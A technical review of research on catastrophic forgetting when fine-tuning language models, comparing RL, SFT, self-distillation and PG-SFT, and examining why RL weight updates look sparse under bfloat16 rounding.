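Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour, and later training can erase it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) first used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model to behave safely. It then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and with or without LoRA.

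The score for safe responses fell as the KL per token from the safety-trained model grew, although the mathematics problems were unrelated to safety. The helpfulness score also fell, and nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models kept more of both scores. Shenfeld and colleagues found a different result when they varied model size, but they compared forgetting at a given accuracy on the new task, whereas Sabbaghi and colleagues compared it at a given KL.

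How much safety a model loses at a given KL also depends on how it learned to be safe. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, which a policy can raise while still giving some very bad responses. Later fine-tuning may make those responses more common. Sabbaghi and colleagues asked how low the reward could fall if fine-tuning moved the policy by at most ρ nats in the worst possible direction. For small ρ, the answer is approximately

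average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

Two models with the same average reward can differ in how much of it they could lose. FRPO replaces the average reward with −λ·log E[exp(−r/λ)], which gives extra weight to low-reward responses. With λ = 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8, while a policy that earns 1 on 80% of its responses and 0 on the rest scores 0.32, even though both average 0.8.

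When Mistral models trained by each method were fine-tuned under 48 settings of SFT, the FRPO models kept more of their safety reward than the GRPO models at a similar KL. Weaker learning does not explain the difference, because the two kinds of model had nearly the same accuracy in mathematics (56.2% and 55.5%) after the GSM8K training described above. The formula explains the direction of this result better than its size, because it applies to small changes measured over whole responses, and a shift of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over 200 tokens.

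The same approach helped preserve mathematical skill. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with GRPO and one with FRPO, both scored 73.0% on a mathematics benchmark. After SFT on programming data, the GRPO version's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO version's to 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost equal. So later SFT can weaken skills learned through RL, even if RL itself does little damage to older skills.

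These safety curves come from supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether RL would reduce safety less at the same KL. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the average loss across tests, including two safety tests, was close to zero in most GRPO runs, which suggests that RL on a neutral task does little harm to safety. But when Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make their safety-trained models more helpful, a goal that conflicted with safety, the models became less safe, and the versions that gained slightly more helpfulness lost more safety.

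## Is sampling from the current model the cause?

RL differs from SFT in more than the source of its training responses. It also learns from wrong answers, turns rewards into advantages, often has a KL penalty or clipping, and tends to use a lower learning rate. Experiments that vary these features suggest that the source of the data is the main reason RL moves a model less. But some fixed datasets cause little forgetting and one on-policy method causes a lot, so whether data is on-policy doesn't fully determine how much a model forgets.

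### Wrong answers and the source of the data

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on their chemistry task.

| Objective | Source of the responses | Uses wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Another model | No |

1–0 REINFORCE gives each correct response a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own fresh correct answers. SimPO comes from research on learning from preferences. It takes a correct response y₊ and a wrong one y₋ to the same prompt, and its loss is

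−log σ( log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) − 1 )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training widens the gap between the two log-probabilities, and the pressure fades once the gap is well above 1. Shenfeld and colleagues chose this loss because simply raising one log-probability and lowering the other made training unstable.

1–0 REINFORCE had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO's was similar to SFT's. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO, were much closer to the base model in KL than SimPO and SFT.

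The match between GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE is weaker evidence about the role of wrong answers than it seems, because the two methods differ mainly in the baseline, which does not change the average update. 1–0 REINFORCE gives wrong answers no weight, but raising the probability of correct answers still lowers the probability of wrong ones, because probabilities must sum to one. Giving wrong answers a negative weight mainly changes the noise in on-policy training.

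The SimPO result is more informative, since adding wrong answers to offline data did not make SimPO behave like RL. But the result comes from one loss and one task, and the wrong answers came from another model, so the trained model may not have been likely to make those mistakes.

The cleanest comparison is between 1–0 REINFORCE and SFT. Both only raise the log-probability of correct responses, and neither has a penalty. They differ in that 1–0 REINFORCE uses the model's own responses and generates new ones as the model changes. The comparison can't show which of these two differences matters more.

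### Does reward variance restrain the updates?

Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the size of the updates. They define the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on old tasks. The risk is high when the update changes weights to which the model's old outputs are sensitive. Their theorem compares an RL update with an SFT update on the same prompt:

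expected risk of RL update = Var(r) · (risk of SFT update) + error

For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is at most 0.25 and falls to 0.09 at 90% success and about 0.01 at 1%. On this account, RL does little damage to old skills because its updates are small, especially on prompts the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

This formula fits poorly with GRPO, the main algorithm in the paper's experiments. The theorem assumes that the advantage is the reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 at any success rate and cancels the variance factor. If that factor explained retention, models trained with GRPO should forget clearly more than models trained with RLOO, which omits this division. In the paper's experiments, they forgot almost equally. An optimiser such as AdamW would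 also cancel much of any uniform reduction in gradient size, because it rescales gradients.

In another experiment, they removed prompts on which the model's sampled responses never earned more than a minimal reward. They expected this to make training steadier, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. The increase is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which prompts with little variation in reward should carry little risk.

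Chen and colleagues tested the role of the advantage by replacing GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which weights each response by its raw reward. Without a baseline, the average squared weight is p instead of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At 90% success, this factor, which is supposed to protect old skills, would be 0.9 instead of 0.09. The table gives gains on the trained task and average losses on other tasks, in percentage points.

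| Model | Trained on | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE caused no forgetting on average. The Countdown result is weak evidence, because REINFORCE learned far less than GRPO there. The MMLU result for Llama is stronger, because REINFORCE gained 8.6 points without getting worse on other tasks, while SFT gained slightly more but got much worse on them. On IFEval, REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO in both models without learning more. GRPO's way of computing advantages therefore seems to reduce forgetting when training on IFEval, but most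 of the retention does not depend on it.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues' account as a claim about negative examples, and cite their own four-way test as evidence against it. The test also counts against the variance formula, because 1–0 REINFORCE has no baseline and still behaved like GRPO.

### The penalty, clipping and the learning rate

The explicit KL penalty is not the main cause either, at least in runs of this length. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one. Removing it barely changed the trade-off in Chen and colleagues' experiments, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Removing it also barely changed the final accuracy in Lai and colleagues' experiments.

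Clipping can't explain Chen and colleagues' results, because they updated the model immediately after generating each batch, which left nothing to clip.

A lower learning rate for RL also can't explain why SFT caused more forgetting in this study, because both methods used the same rates, 10⁻⁴ for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for those with 7 to 8 billion. SFT caused severe forgetting at both rates. The learning rate still affects how much forgetting a given method causes.

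### Why does SFT on a model's own correct answers cause forgetting?

If on-policy data is the cause, the simplest way to imitate RL would be to sample answers from the starting model, discard the wrong ones and run SFT on the rest. This procedure targets π\*, the perfect policy closest to π0. Experiments with this approach have given opposite results.

Shenfeld and colleagues' oracle SFT, which draws its labels from π\*, had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than RL on ParityMNIST, a digit task in which any digit of the right parity is a correct answer. They compared the methods over 15 learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with one or two passes over the data. Calculating π\* requires knowing every correct answer, which is rarely possible with text.

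Self-SFT, the version that Chen and colleagues used on language models, caused severe forgetting. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model, π0, and trained it on all the correct ones for two passes. In the six settings where they measured forward KL from π0, it was roughly 7 to 26 times as large for the Self-SFT model as for the GRPO model.

Generating new data during training prevented most of the forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new responses at the start of each round, and ordinary SFT trains it on the correct ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using IFEval and MMLU. They ran enough rounds to match the accuracy of SFT on a larger model's responses. Iterative-SFT caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. It uses no KL penalty, negative examples or advantages, so this is the best evidence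 that RL preserves earlier abilities by training on new data from the current model.

The projection argument does not predict this difference. With unlimited samples from π0 in the three-answer example, SFT converges to π\* = (5/6, 1/6, 0). A second dataset generated by the trained model would contain the answers in the same proportions, so training on it would change nothing. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT should therefore end at the same policy, and the difference between them must come from something this calculation leaves out.

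This analysis leaves out the small size of real datasets. Self-SFT has at most five responses per prompt, and the policy that fits them best produces only those responses, unlike π\*. Suppose each response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 under π0, or −60 for the whole response. A model that memorised five such responses and gave each a probability of one-fifth would be 60 − ln 5, or about 58 nats, from π0 in reverse KL. If π0 was right 60% of the time, π\* is only 0.51 nats away. Two passes over the data are unlikely to produce complete memorisation, but any movement towards it can take the model further from π0 without making it more accurate.

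ParityMNIST mostly avoids this problem. Each digit has only five correct labels, and the network sees many similar images with different labels, so it learns the proportions instead of memorising one answer per image. Its oracle labels are also unusually easy to learn without forgetting, because they nearly repeat the pretraining data, in which the labels were random digits of the right parity. Oracle SFT shows that offline data can be harmless under these conditions, but that result may not extend to training on a few long responses per prompt.

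Repeated passes over the same data explain only part of the difference. The noise in a repeated batch pushes the weights in the same direction twice, which quadruples the KL, while the noise in two different batches only doubles it on average. Reusing a batch would therefore cause roughly twice as much KL from noise as using a new one, which is much less than the measured gap of 7 to 26 times.

A lower learning rate does not reproduce the effect of new data because, as the previous section described, it also keeps Self-SFT from reaching the same accuracy. One likely reason is that Self-SFT's dataset contains few answers to hard questions. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, five attempts have only about a 5% chance of including a correct answer. Iterative-SFT can add such a problem later, once the model begins to solve it, but Self-SFT can't. To gain more accuracy, Self-SFT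 has to train harder on answers that the starting model could already produce.

In on-policy training, once the model always answers a prompt correctly, the average update for that prompt is zero. The SFT loss on a fixed set of responses keeps falling as the model makes those responses more likely, even after its accuracy has stopped improving. SFT can therefore move the model past the solution closest to its starting point.

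The KL measurements suggest that Self-SFT overshoots. Raising success from 40% to 90% can take a forward KL of as little as 0.75 nats. On IFEval, the Self-SFT models had forward KLs of 52.4 and 25.0. Chen and colleagues do not give a unit, but if these are nats per response, they are dozens of times what such an improvement requires. Overshooting does not explain all the forgetting, however, since the Qwen model forgot a lot after Self-SFT on MMLU despite a small KL.

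The responses in Iterative-SFT are both new and written by the current model, so it is still unclear which property matters. A useful control would draw new responses from π0 for every pass. If this control retained old skills as well as Iterative-SFT does, the problem with Self-SFT would be its small, fixed sample rather than its use of an earlier model.

Two further experiments suggest that a model need not generate its own training data. Chen and colleagues saved the responses that a model generated during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. On ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and the new network matched the RL-trained network's accuracy on both the old and new tasks. In both cases, the data came from a model that had stayed fairly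 close to π0. On-policy sampling may therefore help mainly by producing suitable training targets, which another model can learn from a fixed dataset.

### What a simulation with two peaks can explain

Chen and colleagues base their own explanation on the two directions of KL, measured here from a target distribution T instead of π0. SFT minimises the forward direction, KL(T‖π), which penalises the policy for giving low probability to anything in its training data. They treat RL as minimising the reverse direction, KL(π‖T), which penalises the policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. A policy that minimises reverse KL can settle on one peak of the target and ignore the rest, so RL might seem more likely to destroy old skills.

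One test of this uses bell curves on a number line. The target has an old peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, with 25%. Learning is the gain in overlap with the new peak, and forgetting is the loss of overlap with the old one, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

A policy with a single peak that starts near the old peak behaves as the usual intuition predicts. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. A single bell curve can't cover two distant peaks, so the policy loses much of its overlap with the old peak under both methods.

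The result changes when the policy has two peaks. The policy starts with 75% of its probability in a peak at −3.5 and 25% in one at 0.5, and training can move the peaks, change their widths and shift probability between them. Reverse KL moved the peak at 0.5 to the new target and left the old peak at −3.5 largely intact. For the same gain, forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. The SFT data come only from the new peak, and the policy that fits them best has no old peak, so training with forward KL moves probability out of the old peak.

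The simulation is a useful illustration, but it does not compare forward and reverse KL on equal terms. Forward KL used a learning rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01, a rate at which forward KL did not reach the new target. Chen and colleagues' appendix also defines the target for the two-peak case as the whole mixture. If they measured reverse KL against that mixture, its target included the old skill, which was missing from the SFT data. The simulation also does not represent a language model's old and new tasks, which usually have different prompts, or how one task affects the other through shared weights.

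The link between RL and reverse KL also depends on the explicit penalty:

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = −β·KL(π‖T) + β·log Z

Here T is proportional to π0·exp(r/β), and Z is the constant that makes T's probabilities sum to one. The starting model appears in this target only because of the penalty. At β = 0, T is undefined, so the equation no longer lets us treat RL as reverse-KL minimisation. The simulation therefore can't explain why GRPO without a penalty retained old skills in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. The projection theorem discussed earlier covers training without a penalty, but its assumptions don't hold for ordinary policy gradient.

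### Self-distillation

Some newer methods are designed to combine SFT's detailed training signal with RL's on-policy data. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The student generates a response to the ordinary prompt, while the teacher's prompt includes extra information. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which gives the teacher an expert demonstration and needs no reward function. They report that SDFT reached higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT with substantially less forgetting, and that one model could learn several skills in sequence without losing earlier ones.

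A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Its teacher receives feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). After training on programming problems, SDPO had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO, judged on instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* also tested SFT on successful responses written by the initial teacher. The SFT model learned much less about programming and forgot more. This result resembles the failure of Self-SFT, although SDPO differs from SFT in both its loss and the source of its responses.

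*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model had to learn a sequence of tasks, SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. The paper linked these failures to greater drift in both weights and responses, and to a feedback loop in which the teacher can acquire an odd pattern from the student and then reinforce it. GRPO with a fixed checker has no such loop, because the rule for scoring answers does not change with the model.

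The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a feedback loop has more time to do damage over a sequence of tasks than during training on a single task. But Wang and colleagues show that on-policy data is not enough to prevent forgetting. They conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and its token-by-token guidance is reliable. The theory is still being worked out. *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026) tries to explain why on-policy self-distillation and off-policy SFT cause different amounts of forgetting, and notes that earlier work left the effect of the teacher's hints unresolved.

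### Retaining skills with fixed data

Privilege-guided SFT (PG-SFT) is meant to limit forgetting without sampling from the model during training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed it for models that learn from recorded runs of software agents, and describe it in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*. Each run consists of turns, in which the agent reasons and then takes an action. PG-SFT sets separately for each turn how strongly the model is trained to imitate it.

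The frozen base model scores the recorded tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint about the action the agent took. Suppose a turn has two tokens, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 without the hint and 0.9 and 0.2 with it. The hint adds 0.4 in total. It could have added at most 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, by raising both probabilities to 1, so the turn's coefficient α is 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. The training target for each token then puts 31% of the weight on the recorded token and 69% on the base model's distribution. If a turn's tokens remain improbable even with the hint, α is low and the model being trained hardly imitates the turn.

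Li and colleagues compared PG-SFT with three other methods on the same data: ordinary SFT, SFT with a forward KL penalty towards the base model, and proximal SFT (PSFT), which applies PPO-style clipping to SFT. They also tested a control that used α = 0.35, about PG-SFT's average, for every token. The table shows how many problems Qwen3.5-4B solved in at least one of three attempts. The target task is SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The other benchmarks cover science questions, tool use and programming.

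| Training | SWE-bench (of 89) | GPQA (of 198) | BFCL (of 200) | LiveCodeBench (of 120) | Forward KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 0.0732 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 0.0431 |
| PSFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 | 0.0026 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 0.0080 |
| Fixed α = 0.35 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 0.0057 |

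The KL penalty cut the distance from the base model by about 40% but did not improve retention overall. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that staying close is not enough and that where the model changes also matters. PG-SFT supports this view because it matched SFT on the target task while leaving the other scores almost unchanged.

The control with a fixed α complicates that conclusion. It is mathematically the same as SFT with a stronger KL penalty, weighted about 1.9 times as heavily as the imitation loss. It averaged 62.6% on the three other benchmarks, compared with 60.7% for PG-SFT and 60.6% for the base model. A strong enough penalty therefore preserved other abilities on average, though the science score fell. The model's main failure was on the target task, where it solved fewer problems than before training. The target test has only 89 problems, so chance could explain much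 of the difference in target scores.

The differences were larger on a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. SFT raised its SWE-bench score from 18 to 31 but cut its tool-use score from 102 to 48. Adding the KL penalty brought the tool-use score up to 83, but the SWE-bench score fell to 16, below the original 18. With PG-SFT, the model scored 27 on SWE-bench and 110 on tool use. Li and colleagues caution that they tested only two related models in one field, with few training runs.

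PG-SFT shows that a model can learn from fixed data written by others and stay close to its starting point. But it does so by including the base model's distribution in every training target, which is a selective form of explicit penalty that on-policy RL with β = 0 doesn't have.

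## Does reinforcement learning change only a few parameters?

RL could also protect old skills by leaving most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. RL and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Later studies found a similar gap but traced much of it to the number format used to store the weights.

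### The first measurements

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its stored values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. The table gives some of their results at this tolerance and at a lower one, 0.00000001. DPO and KTO are preference-tuning methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses labelled as better or worse.

| Model | Method | Unchanged, usual tolerance (%) | Unchanged, strict tolerance (%) |
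|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |

The strict tolerance lowers some of the highest figures considerably, but all of them stay far above those for SFT. At the usual tolerance, 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps.

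The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of entries changing in nearly every weight matrix. The exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside the network. They hardly changed.

The changes also had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and a sparse change can have full rank. If training alters every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and nothing else, it changes 0.02% of the entries, but the change has the maximum rank of 4,096.

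This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Thinking Machines that RL works well with rank-1 corrections, because rank counts every direction equally, however small the change in it. Rounding alone can turn a rank-1 change into a full-rank one, because it shifts each entry by a slightly different amount. Rank also doesn't distinguish RL from SFT, since Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every algorithm they tried.

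### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They recorded which weights a finished run had changed, went back to the starting model and repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an on-policy RL method that also rewards intermediate steps.

The repeated runs did at least as well as the originals, in which all the weights could change. With PRIME, the repeated run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original. With DPO, the repeated run averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for the original. The two DPO models ended with 94.0% of their weights the same, and the two PRIME models with 90.5%.

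Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights ended both runs at their starting values. In the published Tulu 8B model, 76% of the weights fall into this group. If the DPO run was similar, the two models matched on about three-quarters of the weights that could have differed (18 of the remaining 24 percentage points). Mukherjee and colleagues add that the models were identical under a tolerance of 0.0001, but a tolerance that loose would probably hide many of the changes that training made.

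The accuracy results are more informative. They show that a model can do without any changes training makes to its other weights, but ordinary training may still change those weights.

### Does the training data determine the sparsity?

The KL penalty does not cause the sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They suggest the updates are sparse because a model needs only small changes to learn from responses it was already likely to produce. They also compared methods that use different kinds of data.

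| Method | Training responses | Unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with rejection sampling | The model's own correct responses | 91.2 |
| RAFT++ | The same, with new responses during training | 69.4 |
| DPO, after SFT on similar data | Close to what the model would write | 81.4 |
| DPO, without that SFT | Outside data | about 7 |
| Ordinary SFT | Outside data | 6.8 |

The pattern fits their explanation, and it shows that neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss determines the sparsity. But the rows come from different models, several of them public checkpoints, trained with different recipes, so the data is not the only thing that varies. Differences in learning rate are especially important because of how computers round weights.

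### How bfloat16 hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. For a weight near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding erases a net change smaller than half that, about 0.00006.

Suppose each training step moves such a weight by 0.000001, which is the learning rate in DAPO and a typical size for a step with AdamW. If 1,000 steps all go in the same direction, the weight moves by 0.001, or about eight gaps, and the stored value changes. If the steps go up and down at random, the weight typically ends up only about 0.00003 (√1,000 × 0.000001) from where it started. The stored value then stays the same about 95% of the time, even though the weight moved at every step.

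A higher learning rate changes this completely:

| Size of each step | Steps in one direction before the change shows | Chance that 1,000 random steps change the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 123 | 0.01% |
| 0.000001 | 62 | 5% |
| 0.00001 | 7 | 82% |

SFT often uses a learning rate about ten times that of RL, as it did in Lai and colleagues' experiments. In this example, that difference would lower the share of unchanged weights from 95% to 18%, even with the same data and loss. Comparing the sparsity of RL and SFT updates is therefore not very informative unless both used the same learning rate and a similar number of steps.

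Two experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between adjacent values. The resulting models performed identically, but their weight changes were not sparse. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

Rounding may also explain why the layer-normalisation weights seemed not to change. These weights often have values near 1, where rounding hides any change smaller than about 0.002 to 0.004. At 0.000001 per step, a weight would need at least about 2,000 steps in the same direction before the change became visible.

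Zhu and colleagues also corrected how changed weights are counted. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses changes to very small weights. If a weight goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002, it has doubled and moved by about 134 times the gap between bfloat16 values at its starting point, yet it counts as unchanged. They replaced the fixed tolerance with 0.1% of the weight's size. This is smaller than the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same.

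By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. In the 14-billion-parameter models that Huan and colleagues trained from the same base model, RL left 68.3% unchanged and SFT on "thinking" solutions left 18.8%. The lowest figures for RL, 38.4% and 36.3%, came from the two versions of ProRL, the only models in the comparison known to have had very long training.

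Longer training should reduce the sparsity, but more and more slowly. With random steps of 0.000001, about 5% of weights near 0.02 have changed after 1,000 steps, 33% after 4,000 and 63% after 16,000. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights level off at around 80% in a PRIME run and took this as a sign that most of those weights would never change, but the curve can flatten in this way even when every weight is still moving.

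### What float32 master weights change

RL software commonly keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, called the master weights. The optimiser updates this copy, and the software rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. Near 0.02, float32 values are about 0.000000002 apart, so the master copy can record a step of 0.000001. After 62 such steps in one direction, the bfloat16 copy changes too. Without master weights, rounding would erase each step separately, so even 1,000 steps in one direction would leave the weight unchanged.

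Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five RL settings. Between one transfer of weights and the next, only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the float32 weights did. The format of the rounded copy made a large difference:

| Format | Weights that changed between transfers (%) |
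|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5 |
| float16 | 2.4 |
| bfloat16 | 0.6 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07 |

Float16 has the same number of bits as bfloat16 but uses more of them for precision, so it shows more of the small changes. These figures cover short intervals, and the share of changed weights grows over a run as different weights cross their rounding thresholds. The measurements still show that the optimiser is updating nearly all of the weights that appear unchanged.

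Developers can still use the sparsity to send less data. Large RL systems often train on one set of machines and generate responses on another, so they must repeatedly send the new weights from the first set to the second. *SparseRL-Sync* sends only the bfloat16 values that changed, along with their positions. If a value takes two bytes and its position takes four, sending 0.6% of the weights takes about 1.8% as much data as sending all of them, roughly a 55-fold reduction. The measured reduction was 32- to 54-fold for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, and 60- to 101-fold after compression. The receiving machines end up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer, and over 500 training steps the reward curve was nearly indistinguishable from that of a run with full transfers.

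The system has to work weight by weight because almost every weight matrix has some changed weights. Only 5% to 6% of the tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) had no changes between transfers. Even in the model's "experts", separate blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token, 98% of the tensors changed in every one of ten transfers.

### Do the updates avoid the principal directions?

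Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that training really does favour certain parts of the network. They say the number format alone can't explain the sparsity, because the optimiser keeps its copy of the weights in float32. That doesn't follow, because the random steps in the example above leave most stored weights unchanged without favouring any part of the network. Their evidence about where the changes fall is more interesting.

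Zhu and colleagues propose a "Three-Gate" account of RL. In this account, each update is limited in KL, the structure of the pretrained model steers the update away from the weight matrices' principal directions, and bfloat16 hides the smallest changes. Principal directions are defined using singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with a strength called its singular value. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values, and they have the most influence on what the matrix does.

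For the steering, they cite a standard result about matrices. If an update changes a matrix by ΔW, the angle θ by which its top k directions rotate satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. With singular values of 3 and 1 and a change of size 0.01, the rotation is at most about 0.3 degrees. The bound holds for any change of that size, whatever algorithm produced it. It explains why a small update leaves the principal directions nearly intact, but gives no reason for RL to prefer some directions over others.

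Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, applied Zhu and colleagues' measurements to a third method, on-policy distillation. This method works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is a separate, stronger model. They started the RL and distillation runs from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used mathematics prompts from the same source. For SFT, they measured the earlier change from the base model to that SFT model.

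| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of principal directions in one layer | over 10° | about 1° | under 0.5° |
| Relative change in singular values (order of magnitude) | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Changed weights that were among the smallest 30% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

Distillation fell between SFT and RL on all four measures. The two on-policy methods, distillation and RL, disturbed the principal directions much less than SFT did. But they also differed clearly from each other, so sampling from the current model does not fully determine the size or sparsity of the changes. Distillation moved the weights further than RL did, which would by itself make its updates less sparse and its rotations larger.

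The last row of the table suggests how much rounding contributes to the apparent steering. The possible stored values are closer together for small weights, so a change of a given size is more likely to alter the stored value of a small weight. Suppose training moves every weight by exactly 0.00003. The stored value then changes only for weights smaller than about 0.008. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, these are about 30% of the weights. An update that is the same size for every weight would therefore seem to avoid large weights.

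This matters because Zhu and colleagues define principal weights as the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, and those tend to be large in the original matrix too. They found that RL changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance. When they left out principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap between principal weights and changed weights fell further, which would also be expected from rounding. They would have to compare the changes in the float32 copies to separate the effects of rounding from those of steering.

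### Why do different runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues also compared five models that other developers had trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights changed in both of two runs divided by the number changed in at least one. In one block of the network, the overlap averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

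If two runs each change 60% of the weights at random, both change 36% and at least one changes 84%, a ratio of 0.43. To reach 0.58, they must share about 44%. A weight changed in one run then has about a 73% chance of having changed in the other, instead of 60%. The two sets of changed weights clearly overlap more than chance would predict, but they are far from identical. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar partial overlap between two DPO runs with different random seeds, which shared about 60% of their changed weights when chance would give 37%.

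Part of the overlap must come from rounding, since all the runs start with the same small weights. But the changed weights also formed bands along the rows or columns of the matrices, which appeared early in a run and stayed in the same places. Rounding would produce bands only if the small weights were arranged in bands, which Zhu and colleagues did not rule out.

They tried to test the cause directly by altering a Qwen3-4B model without changing its outputs. In one layer, they multiplied two of the attention matrices by rotations that cancel each other out. In another, they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed when training the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model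 causes the pattern.

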